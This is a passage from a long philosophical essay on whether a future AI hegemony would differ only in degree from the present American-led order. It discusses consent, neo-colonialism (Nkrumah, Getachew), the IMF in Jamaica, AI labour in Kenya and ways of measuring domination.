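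A defender of the present order can use these findings to make an argument that republicans should take seriously. A weak state without a protector is often at the mercy of several neighbours. American troops in West Germany protected France from Germany and both countries from the Soviet Union. If one distant power with limited demands keeps away several nearby powers with unlimited demands, the weak state may suffer less domination in total, and someone who cares about non-domination has a reason to permit the arrangement. Gädeke's warning about strong states that judge their own control to be beneficial still applies, but the French had direct experience of living without such a protector.

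The argument depends on how the protector behaves, though, because a dominant state that keeps its neighbours from attacking one another can still attack them itself. Lake counted the post-Soviet region as further support, since Russia dominated it and limited conflicts there. Russia then invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022.

Lake's figures are also better evidence of dependence than of agreement. Panama topped his security index in 1995, six years after the United States invaded it, partly from bases already in the country. He treats a government's long failure to find other trading partners as "tacit acceptance" of American influence. But Canada's government set out in 1972 to depend less on the American market, and by 1995 the United States bought about four-fifths of Canadian exports. Geography explains that dependence at least as well as consent does.

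### A hegemon that limits itself

John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, puts more weight on how the United States has used its power. In *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (2001), he distinguishes three kinds of hegemony. The first rests on coercion, and the second is accepted by weaker states because they find it useful. In the third, institutions restrain the leading state and other states help run the order. He thinks the American order came close to this third kind.

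The restraint works partly through what Ikenberry calls binding. The leading state joins alliances and other institutions that make it hard to act alone. It gives up some freedom of action, and weaker states then have less to fear, so they cooperate without being forced. Washington also compromised to get agreement. After 1945 it wanted open world trade, but European governments feared a depression and wanted more protection for their economies, so the United States moved a long way from its first proposals. Weaker states also have a voice. They elect nobody in Washington, but power there is so divided among the president, Congress and the agencies that foreign governments can usually find someone to lobby.

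Many Western European leaders wanted the United States to stay. The historian Geir Lundestad described American power in Western Europe between 1945 and 1952 as an "empire by invitation", and Ernest Bevin's campaign for an American commitment fits the phrase well. Ikenberry quotes a British diplomat's recollection that when Bevin heard of George Marshall's offer of aid in June 1947, his first thought was that the Americans would not go home as they had after the First World War.

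In terms of the five questions, binding makes it harder for the dominant state to act, and a voice gives weaker states a little counter-power, but both protections are modest. Weaker states can lobby the dominant state but cannot stop it, and a state that has bound itself can often loosen its commitments. A state that was invited to station troops may also refuse to withdraw them when asked. Ikenberry records that when people speculated in the 1950s about a Social Democratic leader winning power in West Germany and asking American troops to go, an Eisenhower administration official joked that the United States would respond by doubling them. France did get American troops to leave by the spring of 1967, but nobody tested whether the United States would comply in Germany.

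### Consent when the alternatives are worse

Lanoszka thinks consent is a poor way to classify hierarchies, but it might still help to justify one. A tenant might sign a harsh lease because every other house on the street is on fire. The lease lets the landlord raise the rent at will and walk in at any hour. The tenant is right to sign, and if the landlord didn't start the fires, the landlord did nothing wrong by offering the house. The signature surely entitles the landlord to some rent. But the tenant would have signed almost anything, so the signature is very weak evidence that the terms are fair.

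Courts have treated rescue at sea in much this way. In an English case decided in 1903, a tug master had demanded "£1,000 or no rope" from a ship in danger. The ship's master agreed, but the judge set the bargain aside and awarded the tug £200 for the rescue instead.

Western Europe in 1949 was in something like the tenant's position, with the Soviet army in Germany. Such an arrangement looks worse if the protector also stops allies from acquiring their own means of defense, as Washington did when it blocked South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear weapons. It looks better if allies stay after the threat has receded. No ally left NATO in the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Ikenberry noted that many governments worried less about American domination than about American departure. Former Soviet allies asked to join. In a referendum in November 1997, 85 percent of Hungarians who voted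 wanted NATO membership, though turnout was only about half. Fear of Russia's return no doubt influenced them, but they had far more choice than Bevin had, so their agreement deserves more weight.

A republican objection would remain even with full consent. A tenant who signs a lease freely still has a landlord who can walk in at any hour. Similarly, consent can make it permissible for a protector to keep its power, but that power is still domination.

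### Whether a state's consent is its people's

In 1912 Adolfo Díaz, the president of Nicaragua, faced a rebellion and asked the United States for help. American marines came and, apart from a short break in the 1920s, stayed until 1933. This was also an empire by invitation if a president's invitation is enough, but unlike the Hungarians, the Nicaraguans did not vote on it.

*How to Run an Empire* (Lake 2020) uses Díaz and Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, to show how the United States rules indirectly through a friendly group inside another country. Lake's model puts policy on a line from 0, which the group's domestic opponents want, to 1, which the United States wants. The friendly group's preference lies in between. On its own, the group achieves a policy of λπ, where π is its effort and λ is its leader's competence. American support worth γ raises this to λ(π + γ). If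 λ is 0.5 and π is 0.8, policy ends up at 0.4, and support worth 0.4 moves it to 0.6. The United States and the friendly group are better off, while the opposition is further from what it wants than it would be without American support.

A small friendly group, as in Nicaragua, needs an autocracy to hold power, and most people regard the hierarchy as illegitimate. If the group is large enough to win elections, as in West Germany, the hierarchy appears voluntary. Lake later developed the argument in *Indirect Rule* (2024). Fordham, who reviewed the book, thinks the mechanism helps explain why so many people in allied countries resent the United States, since American support leaves the opposition there worse off.

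Every democracy binds people who voted the other way, so West German consent still had some value despite an unhappy opposition. Adenauer won four elections, and the Social Democrats, who had opposed joining NATO, accepted membership in 1960. Consent is much weaker if the protector helped decide who won, as the CIA tried to do in Italy in 1948. Zürn (2025), in *Forms of Hierarchy in International Relations*, also objects that Lake's focus on what groups want plays down where their preferences came from. Germans formed their opinion of the alliance in a country the United States had occupied and helped to rebuild. Their opinion may still be right, but it is harder to treat as an independent endorsement.

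### American restraint since 2025

In 2001 Ikenberry argued that other states could feel safe partly because the separation of powers made it harder for any one American leader to turn on them abruptly. In a February interview, Maben's *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (2026), he describes an "executive order presidency" that can damage the international order without congressional oversight, and says the administration is trying to dismantle that order. The threats over Greenland, the sanctions on the International Criminal Court and the June order on Anthropic's models all came from the executive branch, without a vote in Congress.

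Ikenberry expects most of the institutions to survive, because a president cannot leave NATO without Congress and because countries such as Canada and Japan have their own reasons to keep them going. But other governments now know that American voters can elect a president like Trump twice. Ikenberry thinks Congress will have to take back power over tariffs and security before those governments trust the United States again.

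Robert Kagan, who has defended American primacy for decades, declares the American order over in *America vs. the World* (2026). He blames Washington's decision to stop providing global security rather than any loss of strength. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the order is damaged but neither finished nor in need of replacement. It agrees with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, that powerful states exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them, but it also credits American hegemony with open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. It argues that the United States provided these benefits because Americans long took a broad view of their national interest, which included making other countries secure and free. *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026) similarly notes that officials of both parties once believed a liberal order would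 be good for the world as well as for the United States.

These explanations leave the restraint depending heavily on what American officials believed. Republican theorists never counted such beliefs as protection, and the past two years show why. If the order was tolerable because the United States restrained itself, the second premise is weaker now than it was in 2024. Defenders can still point to checks that don't depend on a president's beliefs. Trump dropped the Greenland tariffs under pressure from Congress, Europe and the markets, and the Supreme Court struck down his use of emergency powers to impose tariffs. Defenders can also say that the likely alternatives remain worse. These are respectable reasons not to dismantle the order, but they don't show that the United States does no wrong by keeping its power.

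Public opinion of the United States in allied countries has worsened quickly. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, polled 19,481 people in fifteen European countries in May 2026. According to CBS News' *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally* (2026), 11 percent saw the United States as an ally, half the share in November 2024, and 25 percent saw it as a rival or adversary. Trust in American protection was low everywhere. Jyllands-Posten's *Undersøgelse* (2026) reports that 37 percent of Poles, 20 percent of Danes and 12 percent of Spaniards expected the United States to defend them if they were attacked. *How South Koreans view their relationship with the U.S.* (DeSilver, 2026) reports that a majority of South Koreans had an unfavourable opinion of the United States for the first time in more than twenty years.

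Half of the Europeans in the May poll called the United States a "necessary partner", which suggests that they accept the relationship because they depend on it. Other surveys fit this reading. Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt (2026), in *Europe’s Call for Greater Independence*, found that nearly three in four people in the European Union wanted the EU to go its own way, yet they ranked the United States as its top ally and remained deeply sceptical of China. Kobzová and Zerka (2026), in *Home Alone*, report that Europeans do not expect a permanent break with the United States.

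Neither these figures nor the friendlier ones from earlier years can show whether American power is permissible, because polls measure only whether people accept it. The recent figures do weaken the argument from consent, which was always strongest among America's rich allies. Many governments elsewhere never invited American power, and critics from former colonies dispute that the order was a bargain at all.

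## Critics who say the present order is not tolerable

Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence from Britain in 1957, argued in *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965) that many new states had "all the outward trappings of international sovereignty" while outsiders directed their economies and therefore their policies. He would have agreed that most states live under the unchecked power of others but denied that this is tolerable, so a defender of the reply has to show that he was wrong about the present order.

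### Independence with policy made elsewhere

Nkrumah thought that outside powers usually control weak states through money, although they can also station troops there. An outside power may pay part of the government's running costs, place officials where they can dictate policy, or require the state to buy the outside power's manufactured goods. It may also control the state's foreign exchange through a banking system that it runs. The CFA franc, a currency that France created for its African colonies in 1945, shows how this monetary control can continue after colonial rule ends. France guaranteed the currency's exchange rate and held a large share of the member states' reserves. In January 1994 the African governments halved the currency's value against the French franc, after France had made further aid conditional on their reaching agreements with the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

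The rulers of such a state owe their position to foreign backers more than to their own people. If the people revolt, the backers can sacrifice the government and install another. David Lake describes something similar in his work on indirect rule, but Nkrumah also explains why the weaker side stays weak. The colonial powers had broken up large territories into states too small to support their own industry. These states then had to accept whatever prices richer countries set.

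His objection is close to the republican one. He cared about who decided how foreign investment was used. He did not want to keep foreign investors out, and he thought they might even earn more in an independent country than in a client state. He called neo-colonialism "power without responsibility" because a foreign backer working through a local government, unlike a colonial government, did not have to justify its actions to voters at home.

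His figures are less convincing. In the chapter *The mechanisms of neo-colonialism*, he reports that the prices of raw materials other than oil fell by 33.1 percent between 1951 and 1961, while those of manufactured goods rose by 3.5 percent. The same raw materials would therefore have bought about 35 percent fewer manufactured goods in 1961 than in 1951. But the Korean War had pushed raw material prices to a peak in 1951, so almost any other starting year would show a smaller fall. He also calculates that donors put $6 billion a year into poor countries and took out $11.8 billion. The second figure is larger only because it includes an estimated $5.8 billion that poor countries lost through unfair prices, on top of $5 billion in profit and $1 billion in interest.

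These problems do more to weaken Nkrumah's claim that neo-colonialism drains poor countries than his claim that it controls them. A more serious fault is that he saw foreign control mainly on the Western side of the Cold War. He lists Hungary's uprising among the achievements of Western intelligence services, although Soviet troops crushed it.

The US government formally protested about the book in November 1965 and turned down Ghana's request for food aid. The US was entitled to refuse, but a government that loses aid because of what its president has written has some reason to think the aid came with conditions.

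### How colonial rule shaped sovereignty

Nkrumah thought new states had sovereignty in law but not in practice. A group of legal scholars argues the law itself was part of the problem. Their movement, Third World Approaches to International Law, held its first conference at Harvard in 1997. It built on the work of lawyers from newly independent countries in the 1960s and 1970s, who had mostly seen colonialism as a misuse of international law. Many in the later generation think colonialism shaped the law's basic ideas.

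On the usual account, European states developed sovereignty among themselves, recognised one another as equals, and eventually extended the same status to everyone else. Antony Anghie's *The Evolution of International Law* (2006) asks who had decided that everyone else lacked it. He begins with Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian of the sixteenth century whom many regard as a founder of international law and a defender of the peoples of the Americas. Vitoria's argument, as Anghie reconstructs it, has four steps:

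1. The Indians can reason, so natural law binds them as it binds Spaniards.
2. Natural law gives Spaniards the right to travel and trade in the Indians' lands, provided they do no harm.
3. Keeping them out is an act of war.
4. The Spaniards may therefore use force in self-defence, and may end by conquering the country.

The rule applied equally to both sides, but no Indian fleets were arriving in Seville to trade.

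By the nineteenth century most international lawyers held that states were bound only by rules they had accepted, but they applied this principle only to "civilised" states. European governments still relied on treaties in which African rulers had supposedly signed away their territory, while denying those rulers the legal standing to keep it. In 1894 the Cambridge lawyer John Westlake defined a civilised state as one whose government let Europeans live there much as they did at home. Siam, which no European power colonised, had to let foreigners on its soil live under their own laws. Anghie calls this pattern the "dynamic of difference", in which lawyers first describe a gap between civilised and uncivilised peoples and then justify intervention as a way of closing it.

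Sovereignty can be worth having despite its ugly origin. Anticolonial leaders wanted it for their countries, and many small states now rely on it as their best legal protection. Anghie's history therefore counts against the present order only if the pattern it describes continues. Investment treaties are a plausible example. Thousands of them let a foreign company sue a government before an international tribunal, but they generally don't let the government sue the company. Both countries that sign get the same rights, but a poor country usually has few companies investing in rich ones, so its government faces most of the claims.

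### From the 1960 declaration to the New International Economic Order

Anticolonial leaders also had plans for changing the rules. Nkrumah, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, Eric Williams of Trinidad and Michael Manley of Jamaica wanted independence, but they thought a new state would remain exposed to outside pressure unless international institutions protected it. In *Worldmaking after Empire*, Getachew (2019) argues that they sought non-domination between states, and that historians have mistaken this aim by treating decolonisation as the creation of new nation states. She traces three attempts to achieve this non-domination.

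The first was legal. In December 1960 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including the United States, Britain and France. The declaration condemned the subjection of peoples to "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" and affirmed all peoples' right to self-determination. It rejected the kind of test that Westlake had proposed by ruling out lack of political, economic or educational preparation as a pretext for delaying independence. It also called for non-interference in the internal affairs of all states. But the newly independent states were joining an organisation whose most powerful body gave five states a veto. According to Black Agenda Report, Getachew thinks that the UN Charter built the hierarchy of empire into the institutions that people now praise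 as the liberal order.

The second attempt was federation. Nkrumah and Williams pointed to the United States, where thirteen former colonies had joined together partly for protection against stronger powers. A federation of African or Caribbean states would have a larger market, plan its development jointly and provide for its own security. This was a more ambitious form of the banding together that Pettit recommends to weak states. It failed because most governments did not want to hand their new powers to a central authority, so foreign domination was only part of the reason these states remained small. The West Indies Federation lasted from 1958 to 1962 and broke up after Jamaicans voted to leave.

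The third attempt was the New International Economic Order, a plan to change the terms on which poor countries traded, borrowed and obtained technology. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974) noted that developing countries had 70 percent of the world's people and 30 percent of its income. On those figures, average income in developed countries was a little over five times that in developing ones. The declaration called for a fairer relationship between the prices of poor countries' exports and imports, and for help in acquiring technology. It also affirmed every state's right to nationalise its natural resources without economic or political coercion, and to take part as an equal in solving the world's economic problems.

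Some of these demands were about power and others about income. A republican could support equal participation and freedom from coercion without supporting a particular price for cocoa. Manley and Nyerere thought the two went together, because a government that cannot pay for its imports cannot refuse conditions. According to Getachew's essay in Boston Review (2018), they took the welfare state as their model. Poor countries would act as what Nyerere called a "trade union of the poor", and the UN would help regulate commodity prices and compensate countries when prices fell.

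Western governments were conciliatory in public at first because they feared that other producers would copy the Arab oil embargo. But by the end of the 1970s, costly oil imports, falling commodity prices and rising debts had destroyed most of the poor countries' bargaining power. The World Bank and the IMF opposed the plan and treated the world economy as a matter for experts. In *Adom Getachew on Anticolonial Worldmaking of the Past and Present*, published by the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, Getachew says that modest gains were possible until Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher were in office. She also reports that left-wing theorists such as Samir Amin and Immanuel Wallerstein objected that the rich countries would never concede, and that success would have tied poor countries more tightly to an economy that kept them subordinate.

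### Jamaica and the IMF

Manley's own country, Jamaica, was an early casualty. He became prime minister in 1972 and promised land reform, stronger unions, and more spending on health and education. The economy depended largely on bauxite (aluminium ore), sugar and tourism, and the country imported its oil. In 1974 his government imposed a levy that multiplied its bauxite revenue several times, but the mining companies shifted some production to other countries. By 1977 Jamaica was short of foreign currency and turned to the IMF.

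According to Boston Review, Manley accepted terms that included a 30 percent devaluation of the Jamaican dollar, large cuts in public spending, especially on public employees' wages, and the sale of state assets. A 30 percent devaluation raises the price of a 70-dollar import to 100 Jamaican dollars, an increase of 43 percent. The first agreement collapsed within months because Jamaica missed one financial target by less than 3 percent, and the second was harsher. In 1978 prices rose by about a third while the programme limited wage rises to 15 percent, so even a worker who got the full rise could buy about 14 percent less. Manley broke off talks with the IMF in March 1980. He lost the election that October, after what Phenomenal World (2025) describes as several years of austerity required by IMF loans, and his party kept only 9 of 60 seats.

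A defender of the IMF can say that Jamaica would have had to cut spending anyway. Manley's government had run large deficits and borrowed from its own central bank to cover them, and a lender is entitled to ask how a borrower will repay.

The IMF has more power than an ordinary lender because others wait for its approval. Garcés Arce (2021), in *Republicanismo*, illustrates this with the economist Joseph Stiglitz's account of South Korea's 1997 financial crisis. South Korean officials thought the IMF's policies would be disastrous but kept quiet. They later told Stiglitz that they had been afraid to disagree openly because the IMF could have stopped lending and scared off private investors. In some poorer countries, other donors would not lend without the IMF's approval. The South Korean officials' silence resembles Pettit's third form of control, in which intimidation keeps a proposal off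 the agenda, although these officials knew what they were giving up.

The IMF's conditions covered Jamaica's wages, currency and public ownership, and control over these is among the basic liberties of states. The IMF had rules and had to negotiate, so it could not act entirely as it liked, but Jamaica had a tiny share of the votes that made those rules. Jamaica could leave, as it did in 1980, only by going without money it badly needed. Its position was worse than Britain's in 1956, because Britain could get its loan by ending a war it had chosen to fight, while Jamaica's government had to abandon much of the programme on which it had won two elections.

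### Domination without a dominator

The fall in commodity prices that hurt Jamaica is harder to classify. Suppose a country depends on exporting cocoa to a thousand foreign companies. None is large enough to set the price, and none wishes the country harm, but the price halves and the government has to close schools. On Pettit's theory, the country is vulnerable, but nobody has dominated it.

The philosopher Mark Rigstad thinks this is a defect in the theory. He argued in 2011 that Pettit treats peoples as more separate than they are and overrates what self-sufficient states can do to keep their own citizens free. Pettit also looks for an identifiable agent who dominates others intentionally or negligently, and so overlooks domination that arises from the structure of the world economy. Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore, in *Domination and Global Political Justice* (2015), likewise allow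 that people can suffer domination through the overlapping and perhaps unintended effects of many agents' actions. They cite the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that white supremacy operates across borders without central organisation.

Garcés Arce objects that Pettit and other recent republicans revived republicanism as a theory of free individuals and neglected its older concern with free states. The criticism fits Pettit's early book on republicanism, but his later work on international relations discusses economic sanctions and threats as well as invasion.

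Pettit can answer Rigstad that laws, markets and customs make it easier for agents to dominate others but do not themselves dominate anyone. Jamaica needed a loan because of the price of bauxite, and the IMF then had power over the terms. This account covers much of what the structural critics describe, and it shows whom to hold responsible. It works less well when no lender appears and the country simply becomes poorer under trade rules it had little part in writing.

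But if every harmful dependence on a market counts as domination, the term again covers too much, since Norway depends on the price of oil too. A reasonable middle position is to ask whether people could change the rules and who could stop them. The New International Economic Order was an attempt to change the rules, and the governments and institutions that defeated it were identifiable agents. Although nobody controlled the price of cocoa, these agents' power to keep the rules as they were could count as domination even on something like Pettit's terms.

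### Growth, bad government and the uses of sovereignty

The best-known reply to these critics is that some poor countries became rich within the order they condemn. In 1960 the average South Korean was slightly poorer than the average Ghanaian, but by the 2020s was more than ten times as rich. Taiwan and Singapore also grew quickly by selling to richer countries, and since 1990 more than a billion people, most of them in Asia, have escaped extreme poverty. Nkrumah was wrong, at least as a general rule, to think that neo-colonialism had to hold down living standards to serve its purpose.

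Critics answer that South Korea and Taiwan protected their infant industries and directed bank lending, policies that loan conditions later discouraged in other countries. They add that Washington tolerated these policies because it needed both countries as allies against communism. This argument is partly persuasive, but critics who make it also concede that dependence on a great power can leave room for development. Growth does not settle whether American power was domination, since South Korea was already growing fast in 1976, when it gave in to American threats over its nuclear programme. But growth does make it easier to argue that the arrangement was worth accepting.

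Another reply is that governments ruin their own countries. Nkrumah's government gave itself the power in 1958 to detain people for five years without trial, and it made Ghana a one-party state in 1964. It also chose to pay cocoa farmers much less than their crop earned abroad. In Jamaica, the voters themselves removed Manley. Ambursley, in *Jamaica*, agrees that foreign companies, the IMF and the CIA worked against Manley, but contrasts his fall with Salvador Allende's in Chile. Many poor Chileans stood by Allende until soldiers overthrew him, whereas Manley lost the votes of some of the poor people he had promised to help.

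Jamaica's later history also supports this reply. Between 2012 and 2023 it cut its public debt from about 144 percent of national income to 72 percent, partly under new IMF programmes. A committee that included bankers, employers and unions monitored the government's progress and reported to the public. Growth stayed slow, but governments of both main parties kept to the plan. Conditions seem more acceptable when people in the country can monitor them, though Jamaica still had to satisfy the IMF.

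Bad government and foreign power often support each other. In the late 1970s the IMF placed a German banker, Erwin Blumenthal, in the central bank of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He warned in 1982 that corruption under President Mobutu Sese Seko left creditors no prospect of being repaid. The IMF and Western governments kept lending to Mobutu, a Western ally, and Zaire's people suffered both from their ruler and from the foreigners who helped keep him in office.

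The most serious objection to the anticolonial position is that rulers use sovereignty to shield their crimes. In 1975 the Organisation of African Unity held its summit in Kampala and made Idi Amin its chairman while his soldiers were killing Ugandans in large numbers. Nyerere's government refused to attend. After Amin's army attacked Tanzania in 1978, Nyerere sent troops who drove Amin from power the next year. Several African governments objected that Nyerere had broken the rule of non-interference. Getachew accepts that postcolonial states fell short of their democratic and egalitarian aims, and that the larger project shrank to a minimal defence of the state. These failures are a strong reason not to treat every government's independence as sacred, but a much weaker reason for outside control, because the powers that would judge a government unfit have so often stood to gain from doing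 so.

### Writing on AI as empire

Postcolonial writers on AI usually begin with labour and resources rather than superintelligence. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares companies such as OpenAI to colonial empires. She argues that these companies take other people's writing and images as raw material and rely on cheap labour abroad, while controlling much of the research that could reveal their faults. Rachel Adams, who runs a South African research centre on AI governance, argues in *The New Empire of AI* (2025) that the technology is widening colonial-era divisions between rich and poor countries.

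Kenya is a standard example. In 2021 OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama to have Kenyan workers label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that its models could learn to avoid them. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between about $1.30 and $2 an hour. A defender of the present order can fairly say that nobody conquered Kenya to get this labour and that the workers chose the jobs. A critic will ask how good their other choices were, and what a government that wants such jobs can demand of the companies that bring them. The critic is objecting more to the structure of the international order than to domination by any single power.

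Hao's most useful point for the argument about hegemony is that every empire claims to be the good one and says it must grow strong enough to defeat an evil one. People often make the same argument for an American lead over China. Her comparison does not show that they are wrong, since one power can be much worse than another. But states that heard this claim from Britain or France have reason to ask who will hold the United States to its promises.

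The demand for equal participation has also returned. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue in which every member state can discuss how to govern it, but neither has binding power. The following month an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. One aim of the 1974 declaration was to give developing countries "access to the achievements of modern science and technology". Fifty years later, their access still depends on the consent of the countries that own the technology.

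### One master or several

These critics agree that the present order is unjust but disagree about whether a single hegemon would be worse than several rival powers. Nkrumah saw advantages and dangers in rivalry. He wrote that a client state may be unable to survive without a master but "may still have the ability to change masters". In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help build Egypt's Aswan dam, and the Soviet Union later paid for much of it. Nkrumah had used the same rivalry to get a dam on the Volta, which John F. Kennedy's government agreed in 1961 to help finance, partly for fear that Moscow would do so instead. But the American-owned aluminium smelter that bought most of the dam's electricity paid a very low price and imported its raw material instead of using Ghana's bauxite.

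The danger was war. Nuclear weapons kept the great powers from fighting each other directly, so they fought in small countries, where a few thousand marines or a mercenary force could decide the outcome. Nkrumah opposed both domination by one power and a choice among several dominant powers. His remedy was a united Africa, too large for such forces to subdue.

Getachew is more worried about a power without rivals. She links the decline of self-determination and of the UN to a "newly unrestrained American imperialism", and has said the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya helped lead her to the subject. Amin, an Egyptian economist, hoped for a world with several centres of power, in which poor countries could put their own needs ahead of the demands of the world market.

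Kavita Krishnan, an Indian Marxist and feminist, rejects that hope. She argued in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that talk of a multipolar world had become a cover for authoritarian governments in Moscow, Beijing and New Delhi, which dismiss human rights as a Western imposition. Having more great powers may give a weak government more room to bargain without giving its citizens any protection from that government. A country that borders one of those powers may not even gain room to bargain. By Nkrumah's reasoning, an AI hegemon might end the wars that great powers fight in other countries, but a client state would have no other patron to turn to.

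## Whether domination comes in degrees

If Nkrumah's client state lost its chance to change masters, most people would say that it had become more dominated. The reply's third premise is that AI hegemony would differ from the present order only in degree, so it depends on comparisons like this. Someone could object that the comparison makes no sense, because a state either has a master or does not.

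The English clergyman William Paley complained in 1785 that republicans treated freedom as all or nothing. Republicans today mostly reject that description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists generally accept that domination comes in degrees and that people can suffer it even if nobody has total power over them. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) answers Paley by listing five ways in which one agent's power over another's choice can vary. The power may be lasting or depend on a lucky opportunity. Its holder may use it or leave it unused. The holder may be able to remove an option, attach a penalty to it or mislead the other person about it. The holder may face large or small obstacles and risks, and may find intruding more or less congenial.

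The holder's feelings are a surprising item on the list. If a squeamish master is less able to interfere than a brutal one, he also dominates his slaves a little less, and republicans have always resisted the idea that a master's good character reduces his domination. Perhaps Pettit means only that some people cannot bring themselves to do certain things. Even so, a weaker state could hardly rely on this, because the stronger state's next president may find interfering much easier.

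### Intensity and extent

In *Sommario per punti*, a summary of the 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit (2000) distinguishes two ways domination can vary, in intensity and in extent. Domination is more intense when the stronger party could interfere more severely, more easily or more arbitrarily. It is more extensive when it covers a wider range of choices.

The intensity of domination and the range of choices it covers can vary separately. In 1976 the United States could threaten the alliance on which South Korea's survival might depend, but it used that threat mainly to stop a nuclear weapons programme, so its power was intense but narrow. The IMF's conditions for Jamaica covered a much wider range of choices, but its power was less intense because Jamaica could break off the talks, and eventually did.

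Pettit gives intensity priority over extent. He also holds that making people as free as possible requires them to be equally secure against domination, but not to have equally many choices. If intensity comes first, South Korea's position was worse than Jamaica's, provided that the threat to the alliance was as serious as it looked. A Jamaican whose government had to abandon most of its programme might reasonably disagree. No neutral formula settles how many lesser choices are worth one vital one, so some cases have no agreed order. But if one power's domination is both more intense and more extensive than another's, everyone can agree that it dominates more, however they weigh the two.

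### Measuring control by its effect on choices

In a 2010 paper on the law of peoples, Pettit measures control by how much the stronger party's presence raises the probability that the weaker party does what the stronger wants. If that probability is p₀ in the stronger party's absence and p₁ in its presence, the degree of control is p₁ − p₀.

Imagine a small state voting on resolutions in the UN General Assembly. Left alone, it would side with the stronger power in 30 percent of votes. Under today's pressure it does so in 50 percent, and under a hegemon it would do so in 95 percent. These numbers are invented. If the whole increase comes from threats and penalties, and none from persuasion, the stronger power's control rises from 0.20 to 0.65:

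| Invented case | Votes with the stronger power | Control (p₁ − p₀) | Share of the state's dissenting votes that pressure removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is left alone | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Today's pressure | 50% | 0.20 | 29% |
| A hegemon that cares about every vote | 95% | 0.65 | 93% |
| A hegemon that cares about one vote in ten | 36.5% | 0.065 | 9% |

The last column divides the increase in agreement by 1 − p₀, the share of votes in which the state would have dissented without pressure. This corrects for the limit that simple subtraction places on the control a close ally can show. An ally that would have voted with the stronger power 90 percent of the time anyway can never score above 0.10. If pressure raises its agreement to 99 percent, subtraction gives only 0.09, while division gives 0.9, because nine-tenths of its dissent has disappeared.

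Neither version accounts for which choices are involved. A power that decides how a state votes on a hundred routine resolutions could score higher than one that interferes once, to decide who governs that state. In 1968 Czechoslovakia already voted with the Soviet Union at the UN, and Dubček's government intended to remain an ally. Measuring Soviet control by Czechoslovakia's votes would have shown very little of it in the months before the invasion.

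The last row of the table shows the more serious problem. A hegemon that cares about only one vote in ten, and leaves the state alone on the rest, gets its way in 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 95 = 36.5 percent of votes. Its measured control is about a third of what it is under today's pressure, although it could decide any vote it liked. The kindly slave-owner likewise scores low because he seldom minds what his slaves do.

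A republican can repair the measure by asking how much the stronger power could raise the probability if it tried. Both hegemons then score 0.65. But the same test must apply to the present order, in which the United States does not use all of its leverage over how small states vote. The 0.20 reflects only the pressure it applies now. The figure might be far higher if it threatened to cut a small state off from the dollar over every vote. The repair therefore makes the domination in the present order look worse too, and it may narrow the gap between that order and hegemony.

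p₀ is also hard to determine outside an invented example. In December 2017 Donald Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted against his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The General Assembly condemned the recognition by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions. Some of those 35 governments probably abstained because of the threat, but nobody can observe how they would have voted without it. For a state such as South Korea, even describing the comparison is hard. A world without American power would have included a stronger North Korea, so the right baseline is probably a United States that defends South Korea and asks for nothing in return, which has never existed.

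### Lovett's dimensions

Frank Lovett's 2010 theory does not require such a baseline. Lovett held that one party dominates another to the extent that the weaker party depends on the relationship, the stronger has more power within it, and the stronger can use that power arbitrarily. The weaker party is more dependent the more it would lose by leaving. The imbalance of power is how much more the stronger party can do to the weaker than the weaker can do to it. Power is arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules or procedures constrain it.

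Under this scheme, France in 1966 and South Korea in 1976 differed almost entirely in how much they depended on the United States. The United States was much stronger than either country and had similar discretion over its own troops and promises in both cases.

Lovett treats each dimension as necessary for domination, so a worker who could move to an equally good job is not dominated at all. One simple way to reflect this is to score each dimension from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores, so that a zero on any dimension gives zero overall. Suppose a state now scores 0.5 on each dimension and would score 0.9 on each under a hegemon (again, the numbers are invented). Domination would rise from 0.5³ = 0.125 to 0.9³ = 0.729, nearly a sixfold increase. If the scores were added instead, it would rise from 1.5 to 2.7, which is less than double.

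Neither result is a discovery about the world, but the difference between them matters for anyone who argues that hegemony would make states only somewhat more dependent, weaker by comparison and less protected by rules. Moderate changes in all three can add up to a very large change in a state's position, because each makes the others harder to bear. For example, a state that cannot leave the relationship has more to fear from arbitrary power and needs the rules more.

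### Counting likely interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that republicans measure the wrong thing. Carter's *Social Power and Negative Freedom* starts from the intuition that some kinds of power greatly reduce a person's freedom, others reduce it less, and others don't reduce it at all. Carter and Kramer share a theory that *The Republican Dilemma* (Moen 2020) discusses as "pure negative freedom", which holds that people are unfree to the extent that others prevent them from acting. On this theory, how much a power matters depends on how likely others are to use it. Jeremy Waldron similarly argues that "it is the prospect of interference, not the mere potential, that is important" (quoted in Gädeke 2020, *Does a Mugger Dominate?*).

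Carter and Kramer count combinations of actions as well as single ones, so this theory can explain more than one might expect. The small state whose neighbour threatens its trade can still open its port to a foreign navy or keep the trade, but the threat has removed the option of doing both. Similarly, a slave who can avoid a whipping only by flattering his master is not free to be both rude and unhurt, even if the master never whips him.

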